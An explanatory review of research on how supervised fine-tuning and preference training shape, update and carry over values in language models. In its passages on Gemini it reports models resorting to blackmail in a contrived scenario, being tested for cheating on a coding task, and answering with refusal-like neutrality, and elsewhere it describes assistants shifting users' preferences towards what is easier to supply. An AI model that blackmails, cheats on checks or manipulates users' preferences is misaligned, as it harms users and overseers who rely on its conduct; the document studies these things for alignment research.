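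This is a strong defence of preferences but not of ordinary RLHF, which learns from a stored dataset and does not track its uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that RLHF discourages clarifying questions because it rewards single replies that people rate highly. It trains assistants along Russell's lines in a building game, but only sketches how this might work for language models. Russell lists changing preferences as an open problem. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the interaction begins. It also proves fundamental limits when preferences can adapt during the interaction.

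The two sides are closer in practice than in theory. The good assistant that Zhi-Xuan et al. describe also learns each user's preferences and stays uncertain about them. The two sides still disagree about whether anything other than preferences should be able to override them.

### A mathematical model of evolving norms

An AI system with outdated values might also hold back the people who use it. In a July 2026 Google DeepMind paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero modelled this possibility for a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their model describes how assistants influence users but does not represent SFT or RLHF, so applying it to either is an inference.

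Three things change over time, and the model represents each as a position in a space of values. *V* is what the user values, and *M* is the assistant's picture of what the user values. *E*, the environment, is the set of values that would serve people best under current conditions. At each step, the assistant and the user move as follows:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t) + \text{social influence} + \text{random exploration}$$

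The learning rate λ sets how quickly the assistant updates its picture. When λ is 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap with the user at each step. The number *w* sets how quickly users learn from their environment. The assistant pulls the user back towards its older picture with strength α. The researchers call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard, and it is easier to think of α as influence.

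Now let the environment move at a constant speed *v*, and leave out social influence and random exploration. Eventually all three move at the same speed with constant gaps between them. The assistant covers λ times its distance from the user at each step, so it must trail the user by *v*/λ. The environment pulls the user forward, the assistant pulls the user back, and the net movement has to equal *v*:

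$$w\,(E - V) - \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lambda} = v \quad\Rightarrow\quad E - V = \frac{v\,(\alpha + \lambda)}{\lambda\, w}$$

With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, *w* = 0.05, *v* = 0.002), the user trails the environment by 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's pull. The table shows how much this lag depends on the assistant's learning rate, with *v* and *w* at their defaults.

| Assistant's pull (α) | Assistant's learning rate (λ) | Assistant behind user | User behind environment |
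|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The last row is the closest to a model that developers train once and never update. Tomašev and colleagues do not work out this case, but it follows from their equations. If *M* never moves, the user ends up moving at speed *vw*/(α + *w*), which is a third of the environment's speed with the default settings. The user falls behind by another 0.0013 at every step, so the gap is about 0.8 after 600 steps. It would keep growing without limit, whereas with a slow assistant it levels off. Real users would probably stop listening long before then. In the paper's model, people use the assistant less as it drifts away from them, but its pull on their values stays just as strong.

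The researchers also simulated sudden shocks, in which the best values jump by 0.8 in a random direction. They measured how long the population took to regain 90% of its earlier utility, a score for how well people's values and their assistants' picture of those values fit the environment. Recovery took much longer when the pull was stronger, and longest when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a run of 150 steps with a larger shock of 1.5, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum. People in the second population kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them, which Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap.

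The researchers prove that the trap is temporary, since the effects of any shock eventually die away as long as α, λ and *w* are positive. With the default λ and *w*, and without social influence, the remaining gap eventually halves every 14 steps if the assistant has no pull, every 32 if α is 0.1, and every 89 if α is 0.5. In the last case, the gap would look permanent in a run that stopped 120 steps after the shock.

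The finding that more influence always does more harm depends partly on two assumptions in the model. The first is that the environment fixes which values are best, so falling behind it is bad by definition. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a society can move in a harmful direction, for example by eroding human rights, and that an assistant anchored to older values might then protect people. The second is that the assistant can only pull users towards their past. A real assistant might tell users about new conditions and help them adapt, which would raise *w*. The researchers also did not estimate the model's parameters from data on real users.

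One extension adds a fixed set of values chosen by the developer, which is closer to how companies train chatbots. Suppose conditions favour a value of +1 for one group and −1 for another, while the developer's values are at 0. If the developer's values affect the assistant as strongly as the user's do, there is no social influence, and the other settings keep their defaults, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. A fixed constitution would then make the groups more alike, even if neither group's circumstances had changed.

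### Ways of keeping up

Developers can update a model's values in several ways, which differ more in cost and speed than in the quality of the evidence for them. Almost nobody has tested these methods on norms that actually changed.

| Method | What developers redo | How soon a change can take effect | Evidence on changing norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling demonstrations | The affected examples, then SFT | After a round of annotation and a training run | Indirect |
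| Collecting fresh comparisons | A batch of judgements, then the reward model and RLHF | About weekly in one project | Indirect |
| Discounting old comparisons | The weights in the loss, then preference training | Once enough new comparisons exist | Simulated changes only |
| Looking up rules at the time of use | An entry in a database | Immediately | Rules often improve answers |
| Amending a written specification | The text, the data generated from it, then training | After a training run | Indirect |

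Relabelling is the most direct fix, but it must be thorough. In the shipping test by Baines and colleagues, 2% of contrary examples were enough to overturn what a model had learned from documents. A few old demonstrations missed in relabelling could matter just as much if no others bear on a question. Having a model rewrite the old examples under new guidelines saves labour, but somebody still has to write the guidelines.

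In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and chatbots about once a week. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest chatbot, and the researchers added these comparisons to the existing ones, trained a new reward model and used it to train the next chatbot. They did this to get better data about high-quality answers, but the same routine could also track changing norms. At the $1 to $10 per comparison that Lambert reports, a set the size of Stiennon's, about 65,000 comparisons, would cost between $65,000 and $650,000, though weekly batches can be much smaller.

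Mixing new comparisons with old ones slows the model's response to changes in opinion. If developers collect equal weekly batches for 52 weeks and opinion then reverses, after four more weeks only 4 of the 56 batches, or 7% of the data, reflect the new opinion. Developers could instead keep training the existing model on only the new comparisons. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which studies repeated rounds of DPO, notes that this can make a model forget what it learned earlier, although large studies of post-training often find only moderate forgetting. One remedy is a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier versions, which *Beyond Static Models* includes in its general formula for continual alignment. But this penalty preserves outdated values along with those worth keeping.

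**Discounting old comparisons.** Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, keep all the data but give older comparisons less weight. Their method multiplies the DPO loss for a comparison made at time *t* by a discount that depends on its age at the present time *T*:

$$L = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1}\, L_{\text{DPO}}(i)$$

With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. Suppose the data covers 100 steps and preferences change for the last 20. Ordinary DPO gives 20% of the total weight to comparisons made after the change. With the discount, they get about 65%.

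The experiments fit this arithmetic. Son and his co-authors fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by one reward model up to a certain time and by another after it. When most verdicts changed and the change came late, the discounted version predicted the new preferences up to 20% more accurately than methods that ignored time. When nothing changed, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. In another test, they gradually shifted survey answers from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted version predicted over 60% of preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for the ordinary methods. Adding the date to each prompt did not help much.

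Discounting needs dates on the comparisons but no extra labels and hardly any extra computing. But all the preference changes in these tests were artificial, and Son and colleagues measured how well the trained model ranked pairs of answers, not what it wrote. The mathematical guarantee is also weaker. The bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, compared with the square root in standard results for stable preferences, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. A single discount rate also treats all topics alike, so old verdicts on theft would lose weight as quickly as old verdicts on marijuana.

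**Looking up rules.** The quickest method does not change the model's parameters. *Align on the Fly* (2023) describes a system that stores rules in a database, finds the ones most similar to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. When New Jersey legalised marijuana, for example, someone running such a system could have changed its answers the same day by replacing one entry. The database held 957,778 rules, more than 99% of them Chinese laws and regulations. Only about 4,000 were moral rules, taken from school textbooks, professional guidelines and a collection of social norms.

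The researchers tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. With the rules, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 94.7% on legal questions that GPT-4 had generated from laws in the database, and from 57.2% to 62.3% on questions people had written for law exams. On everyday social norms, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 56.1% to 56.6%, while Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters rose from 35.5% to 47.2% and XuanYuan, a Chinese model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 53.4% to 49.8%. Six of the 15 models did slightly worse on basic morality.

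Looking up a rule therefore helps most when the rule is written down and settles the question. Many social norms are unwritten, and the model must mostly work out for itself what a rule such as "care for others with goodwill" requires. The main tests also measured whether having the rules improved answers, not whether models changed their answers when a rule changed.

Developers can also change the written specification and retrain the model on data generated from it. Bai and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgements replace human comparisons about harmlessness in the reinforcement learning. After amending the principles, developers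 can regenerate the revisions and judgements without asking people to label harmful answers again.

*Deliberative Alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes training models to recall the relevant parts of a safety policy and reason about them before answering. The researchers generated examples of this reasoning with the policy in the prompt, removed the policy before fine-tuning, and then used a judge model that could see the policy to give rewards. The written reasoning makes it easier to check which rule a model treats as relevant. But the model recalls the policy from its training, so if developers amend the policy, the model may keep quoting the old version until they retrain it.

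Companies revise these documents. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Changing the text takes little work compared with collecting tens of thousands of judgements, and outsiders can see and criticise the change. But a revised document does not change a model already in use unless developers retrain the model or add the new text to its instructions.

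How quickly a specification ages depends on how it is written. An instruction to decline all questions about immigration policy could become outdated within a year, while an instruction to treat opposing views fairly could last for decades. Claude's constitution gives judgement a large role because fixed rules cannot anticipate every situation, and Tomašev and colleagues think this should in principle cope better with changing circumstances. However, somebody has to interpret the broader wording, and if a model judges which answers are fair or respectful, it may apply the meaning those words had in its older training data.

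Training a model on documents about a specification can change its behaviour a great deal, but the evidence for this mostly comes from teaching a model one specification. A better test of updating would be to train a model on one version, amend a single clause, retrain it, and check whether the relevant answers change while the others stay the same.

### Should a model follow every change?

A model should be kept up to date only with changes it ought to follow. Keswani and colleagues' participants sometimes changed their answers within a single session, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. A model that copied every such change would be less reliable without being better aligned. Keswani and colleagues think AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but comparisons alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Asking annotators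 for their reasons would help, although people don't always know them.

Even a real change in public opinion can be for the worse. Americans' acceptance of gay relations fell by seven points between 2022 and 2023, and it is not obvious that a chatbot should have become less accepting that year. If a majority came to favour persecuting a minority, a model that tracked opinion perfectly would reflect that view, and old data would be a safeguard against this.

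*Position* (2026) argues that AI should reflect people's aspirations and not their flaws, so it proposes a non-negotiable floor that would rule out many actual human preferences. It also criticises negotiated standards, because people whose values fall below the floor would take part and might get those values approved. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) also argues for principles chosen in advance over observed preferences. One of its examples is a rule against circular preferences, like those of the three annotators who disagreed about immigration. But people agree on the logic of preferences much more readily than on morality. Someone has to choose a moral floor, and people in 1950 would have chosen some rules that most of their grandchildren reject.

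Knowing a norm is different from endorsing it. Someone who asks what to wear to a funeral in another country needs to know what people there expect now, and someone who asks whether marijuana is legal needs the current law. A model should update such answers as soon as it can. Someone who asks whether it is wrong to humiliate a prisoner wants a moral judgement, which a recent poll shouldn't settle. Looking up rules suits the first kind of question. For the second, a slower process that requires people to give reasons for a change seems safer, even if the model sometimes lags behind changes in people's values. Many questions are of both kinds; whether a joke is offensive, for example, depends partly on current norms and partly on whether those norms are reasonable.

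### When the model influences the norms

A model that many people use may also change the norms it is supposed to follow. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average for at least two months. The second example shows that such influence can be good. But if annotators have spent a year talking to a chatbot, their new comparisons will partly reflect the chatbot's answers. Collecting data more often would not remove this influence and could reinforce it.

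*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) treats a person's reward function as part of the situation that the AI system can change, whereas the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning keeps it fixed. Suppose a user wants balanced news, but an assistant gradually gives them a taste for partisan commentary, which is easier to supply. The assistant has done well by the user's new preferences but badly by the original ones. Training that wrongly assumes fixed preferences can reward an assistant for causing such a change.

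Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, including ones that prioritise the person's initial preferences or those from a particular time. Each either permitted influence that people might not want or made the system too cautious to be useful. Son and colleagues favoured present preferences, which is a reasonable way to handle outdated data but doesn't address why the preferences changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that we cannot tell from satisfied expressed preferences alone whether a system respects people's choices or gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

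Influence could also slow change down. In another extension of the DeepMind model, the environment is partly a product of people's own values, because institutions respond to average opinion at a rate κ. If outside forces such as new technology would move the environment at speed *v*, society as a whole moves at:

$$v_{\text{society}} = \frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

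If institutions respond as quickly as individuals learn (κ = *w*), society moves at half of *v* when assistants have no influence, and at a third of *v* with the default settings. New comparisons might not reveal the slowdown, because the annotators' values would also be changing more slowly.

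## Does preference training change the values set by supervised fine-tuning?

Developers who want to update a model's values need to know whether those values come from SFT or from the preference training that usually follows it. Bhatia and colleagues studied both stages in detail and concluded that SFT sets a model's values and that preference training rarely changes them afterwards. Their figures support the claim about SFT better than the claim about preference training.

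They asked Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion their 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training. GPT-4o classified the stance of each answer. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed with its labels 92% of the time. As a further check, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's in 93% of cases.

### How quickly SFT sets a stance

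The researchers fine-tuned each base model on one of two public datasets, neither of which had much to do with values. They used about 256,000 examples from WildChat, a set of conversations between real users and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The Alpaca examples, about 47,000 of them, were short tasks with answers by text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model of that period.

On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15. WildChat had much the same effect on the other three models (0.31 to 0.36), while Alpaca raised their support by between 0.01 and 0.13. The researchers also classified the datasets' own answers on related subjects, and found that 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The shifts are therefore as expected,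 since SFT reproduces the mix of positions in its examples.

The change came early in training. Neutral answers on immigration were already close to their peak at the first saved checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through. The model had seen 64,000 examples by then, but the change may have taken far fewer.

Some of the new neutrality was probably reluctance to answer. Bhatia and colleagues think it came from GPT-3.5, which was known for neutral answers that resemble refusals. When asked whether schools may teach children about different gender identities, the larger Llama model, after SFT on WildChat, produced a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions, followed by an argument that schools should teach this. After PPO on comparisons that favoured supportive answers, its answer began with "Yes, it is okay". A classifier might well label these answers differently, although both support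 such teaching.

### How small is "minimal"?

The researchers then trained the SFT models on about 61,000 comparison pairs from each of two standard datasets. In UltraFeedback, an AI judge had rated answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people had judged answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model. SimPO trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a fixed margin.

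Bhatia and colleagues describe the result as "minimal to no value drift", which is fair for some topics but not others. The table shows how the share of neutral answers changed during SFT on WildChat and then during preference training on UltraFeedback. Both sets of figures appear to be for the smaller Llama model.

| Topic | SFT | Then PPO | Then DPO | Then SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
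| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Preference training undid little of what SFT had done on abortion, but on climate change SimPO undid nearly all of it. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. SimPO's increase is larger than any rise in support that Alpaca caused in the same model, and the researchers treat Alpaca's effects as evidence that SFT shapes values. DPO instead raised opposition by 0.10 on both immigration and climate change, and left support almost unchanged.

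The design also gave SFT an advantage. SFT came first, when the models had not yet learned to behave like chatbots and had the most to change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, was also 40 times as high for SFT as for PPO and SimPO. Developers commonly use lower learning rates in preference training, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to ordinary practice, but it is much weaker evidence that training on comparisons is inherently worse at changing values.

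### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the datasets caused the small changes. Comparisons can teach a stance directly only if the preferred and rejected answers differ in stance, which the researchers call a value gap. They classified the answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and found that the two answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style.

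The formula for the optimum of RLHF shows why this matters. Adding up the probabilities of all the answers that take a stance *s* gives:

$$P^*(s) \propto P_{\text{ref}}(s) \times \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right) \Big|\; s\right]$$

Training therefore scales each stance's share in proportion to the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that take that stance. If the average is the same for supportive, neutral and opposing answers, the shares don't change from their SFT values, even if the model's style improves a lot.

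To test the effect of a wide gap, the researchers took prompts on the 11 topics from the two datasets and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. This produced 9,453 pairs. In one condition they marked all the supporting answers as preferred, and in the other all the opposing ones. The next table shows the change in the share of answers that took the preferred stance, for the smaller Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

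| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference training can overturn a stance that SFT has taught, at least with DPO and a wide value gap. Bhatia and colleagues describe the 0.46 for immigration as a rise in support in their main text, but their appendix shows it was a rise in opposition. They also write that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that SFT had made unlikely. This fits immigration but not abortion, where the share of opposing answers rose by 0.90 and so must have reached at least 0.90.

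### Why the three algorithms differed

Bhatia and colleagues write that a smaller β in DPO keeps the model closer to the reference model, and they report that their tests with different values of β agreed with this. This is the reverse of the standard formula from Rafailov and colleagues, in which a larger β keeps the model closer, as in the earlier two-answer example. The reported results could occur in runs that stop well short of the optimum, because β also scales the gradient that determines each update.

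They also suggest that DPO learns most from pairs whose preferred answer was already fairly likely. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight of a pair depends on something else, namely how wrongly the model currently ranks it:

$$\text{weight} = \text{sigmoid}(\hat r_{\text{rejected}} - \hat r_{\text{preferred}})$$

The rewards that DPO implies are all zero at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of one half, however likely its answers are. A simpler reason why an unlikely stance may not become dominant is that it starts from a lower probability. Multiplying the odds by ten raises a stance's probability from 0.40 to 0.87, but from 0.05 to only 0.34.

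Bhatia and colleagues point to the penalty for straying from the SFT model to explain PPO's small effect, and they found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. But the penalty alone cannot explain it. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.05 as in their experiments, a reward advantage of 0.1, equivalent to winning 52.5% of comparisons, would multiply the odds of a stance by 7.4 at the optimum. Their preference data favored the same stance in every pair, so PPO probably stopped far short of its optimum.

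One likely reason is that PPO trains the model only on answers it writes itself. A model that SFT has taught to stay neutral rarely writes an answer opposing immigration, so the reward model seldom has one to reward. DPO instead trains the model on the opinionated answers that Qwen wrote.

Results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, which take sides more often, fit this explanation. When the preference data favored opposing answers, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 and to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for DPO. The appendix lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen, so one set of figures is probably a copying error, but at least one of the models changed a great deal. The conclusion that PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT therefore holds for the WildChat models but not for all the Alpaca models.

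SimPO has no reference model, and so no penalty for moving away from one, yet it also changed stances less than DPO did. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to SimPO's margin, because updates shrink once the preferred answer is far enough ahead. However, changing the margin hardly affected their results, which counts against this explanation. The learning rate may matter more, since they set it 20 times as high for DPO as for SimPO and PPO. They took the settings for DPO and SimPO from earlier work on those methods, so developers may well see similar differences in practice. But we can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference comes from the algorithms themselves.

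### Gemini with and without the later stages

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), the team applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

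The SFT-only and production models scored similarly across several kinds of tests. Some tests posed dilemmas and measured how often a model chose wrongly or noticed it was being tested. Others measured how often it refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. A coding task checked whether the model cheated when asked to speed up a program. The researchers also looked for undesirable behaviour in responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

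The team did not expect this result. They present it as an informal finding, warn against applying it to other companies' models, and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also think many of the problems their automated raters flagged in the user prompts were false alarms.

Safety tests are also weak evidence about contested values, since a model can refuse to help with a crime whatever its position on immigration. Similar scores also do not show that reinforcement learning cannot change these behaviours. If the later stages mostly rewarded other things, such as correct code, they may not have affected safety, much as training on UltraFeedback did not affect stances on abortion.

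The earlier evidence from other companies is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the benefits of earlier training lasted through reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's work, documents about well-behaved AIs made no difference on average to how the model acted as an agent once it had been trained on reasoning tasks.

### Why filtering the examples often fails

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team reports that when SFT causes an unwanted trait, deleting the examples that show the trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it. The team studied three traits that Gemini showed after SFT: expressing distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario.

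The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the teacher, the trained model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. Both traits largely disappeared when it was trained on Olmo's original answers, which two other models had written, or on answers by Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The prompts were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the teacher. Distress fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, but the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

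The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. The trained model doubted the date when the researchers used Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest, but not when they did the reverse. Yet when they dropped the 734 prompts and used Gemini's answers for all the others, the model doubted the date almost as often as before. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts for which one of the answers involved role-play. It was also easy to pass on in other ways. For example, Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase it.

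The earlier calculation about the fair-minded and the timid adviser may explain why replacing answers works better than dropping them. If each of the 9,266 remaining answers is only 1.001 times as likely to come from a character who doubts the date as from one who does not, together they still multiply the odds in favour of the doubter by about 10,000. Dropping the most revealing answers removes some of the evidence for that character. Replacing them with another model's answers also adds evidence against it. The researchers consider a similar explanation, but they think the remaining data may also contain mild versions of the behaviour that a filter would miss.

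The trained model doubted the date less often than its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but resorted to blackmail more often, so it did not simply copy the teacher. Doubting the date is hardly a value, so only the blackmail result bears directly on moral conduct. The team describes all these results as preliminary.

### Whose values does SFT pass on?

The teacher's influence makes it harder to conclude that models get their values from SFT rather than RLHF. OpenAI had already used RLHF to train both GPT-3.5, which generated WildChat's answers, and text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's. When a Llama model learns from WildChat to avoid taking sides on abortion, it may be copying a habit that GPT-3.5 acquired from human comparisons. Llama would then have learned through SFT a value that RLHF produced. The two teachers passed on quite different stances, however, so RLHF does not give every model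 the same values.

The Gemini comparison may have the same problem. If production versions of Gemini wrote many of the SFT answers, an SFT-only model could resemble a production model because it learned from one. The two would then score alike even if reinforcement learning had originally produced every trait the tests measured. Google DeepMind's team concludes that once developers have given a teacher model a behaviour, for example through reinforcement learning, passing it on to later models becomes easier. But their experiments do not show how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired its own traits. Even if it learned them from an earlier model, the traits must have first come from something other than model-written answers, such as pretraining text, human demonstrations or a reward.

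A training stage's effect is easier to isolate when the model enters that stage with no strong preference. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The stages before the final one normally use balanced data, so in most cases the model enters the final stage with no strong preference for either of the two groups in the study. A clear preference at the end must then come mainly from the final stage. SFT always comes first because it teaches the models to answer with the number of an option, so the design cannot test how preference training would affect a model without SFT.

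The study also found that student models pick up a teacher's value preferences from task data that contains no opinions. This makes it hard to build a neutral starting point by filtering. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tried to build one this way for its DPO experiments, because existing SFT may already have shifted a model's values. The paper sampled 50,000 examples from Tülu 3's SFT data, used a Qwen model to flag and discard any that were relevant to at least one of 66 values, and trained on 19,748 of the rest. This should remove open statements of values. But other models, including GPT-4o, wrote many of Tülu 3's answers, and even answers on neutral subjects may carry traces of those models' preferences.

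Developers who try to update a model's values by collecting new comparisons, but reuse SFT answers written by an older model, may bring back the views they meant to replace. Preference training may not remove those views if the answers in each new pair differ little in the values they express.

A direct test would use RLHF to train one copy of a teacher model to favour immigration and another to oppose it. Both would then answer the same prompts on unrelated subjects, and researchers would train a fresh base model on each set of answers using SFT alone. If these student models differed on immigration, the human comparisons used to train the teachers would have shaped the students' values, even though the students never trained on comparisons. A third student, trained on answers written by people, would help show how much of what developers attribute to SFT comes from the models that write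 the SFT examples.

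## Which method carries values into new situations?

Developers cannot prepare a model for every situation it will meet, so they need values that carry over from training to new situations. Many researchers think reinforcement learning is better at this than supervised fine-tuning. Their best-known evidence comes from a card game and a navigation task, where a program can check the answers. Studies of values have found broad carry-over with both methods, but they rarely compare the two on the same data.

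### Cards and street directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that handles both text and images. In one task, the model received four playing cards and had to combine their numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

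Both versions started from a model that had already been through some SFT. One was then trained with more SFT and the other with PPO, using a program that checked each answer, gave a reward and let the model try again. The table shows accuracy under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
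| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Most of the gap between the methods comes from the damage SFT did. RL improved accuracy under the new rules by 3 to 11 points, while SFT almost wiped out the model's existing ability to use relative directions. Every SFT example used compass directions, so the examples fit "always answer with a compass direction" just as well as "use the kind of direction the prompt asks for". The cheese experiment had the same problem, since its examples fit two values equally well. Examples with varied rules would have ruled out the first reading, so this is a result about SFT on uniform data.

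But the version trained with RL also saw only one rule, and it got better under the other. Shenfeld and colleagues offer a possible explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of why models forget old skills. They found that a model forgets more when training moves its answers on the new task further from its original ones, and that RL tends to find a solution close to the starting model.

Suppose a problem has two correct answers, which the model gives with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the remaining 0.6 goes to wrong answers. A reward that only separates right from wrong doesn't favor either correct answer, so reinforcement learning ideally raises their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps their old proportions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model is then −log 0.4, or 0.92. If the SFT demonstration is the less likely answer, training pushes that answer's probability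 towards 1 and the divergence towards −log 0.1, or 2.30. Both models now answer correctly, but SFT has changed its model much more.

If the SFT examples were correct answers written by the model itself, they would come in the same three-to-one proportion, and SFT would avoid the extra change. The advantage in this example therefore comes from on-policy data, which RL always uses and SFT can also use. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the gap as a matter of data. The researchers accept that RL usually generalises better, but try to close the gap for models that handle images by filtering the SFT examples. They also cite work in which fairly small models reasoned better after SFT on another model's answers than after RL. Chu and colleagues found that RL worked only after SFT had taught the model a stable answer format, so they do not recommend dropping SFT.

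### From card games to values

Some questions about values resemble the card game in that the model only has to apply a rule it has been given. For example, a user might explain that guests in her country should refuse food twice before accepting it. A model that has learned one country's etiquette from uniform examples might fail to apply her rule, much as the navigation model failed to switch to relative directions.

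No fixed rule settles an unforeseen dilemma. The model has to work out which of its values matter most, and no program can check the result. RL then depends on a reward model or an AI grader, whose mistakes, like its good judgements, can carry over to new situations.

Staying close to the starting model helps only if that model's values are worth keeping. In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, PPO left the neutrality that models had learned from WildChat almost intact, even when every comparison favoured taking a side. The shipping test by Baines and colleagues is closer to a direct comparison, and it also shows no clear advantage for RL. The documents about the charter had less effect when followed by RL than when followed by SFT.

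### Rewarding good traits

The most extensive evidence that RL can spread good conduct comes from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots for a visit in 50 minutes, which would require new firmware while most of the robots are working. To answer well, the model should look for a way to avoid the update, or limit it to a few robots that are charging, and say plainly what risk remains. Every conversation came with written criteria like these, and the reward depended on how well the model's answer met them.

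The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. They trained one only on OpenAI's standard RL data, and for the other they replaced 5% of that data with the trait conversations. On new conversations of the same type, the second model scored 0.61 out of 1 and the first 0.41. The second model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations not built from the trait data, which covered deception, cheating, health advice and other subjects. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the second model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

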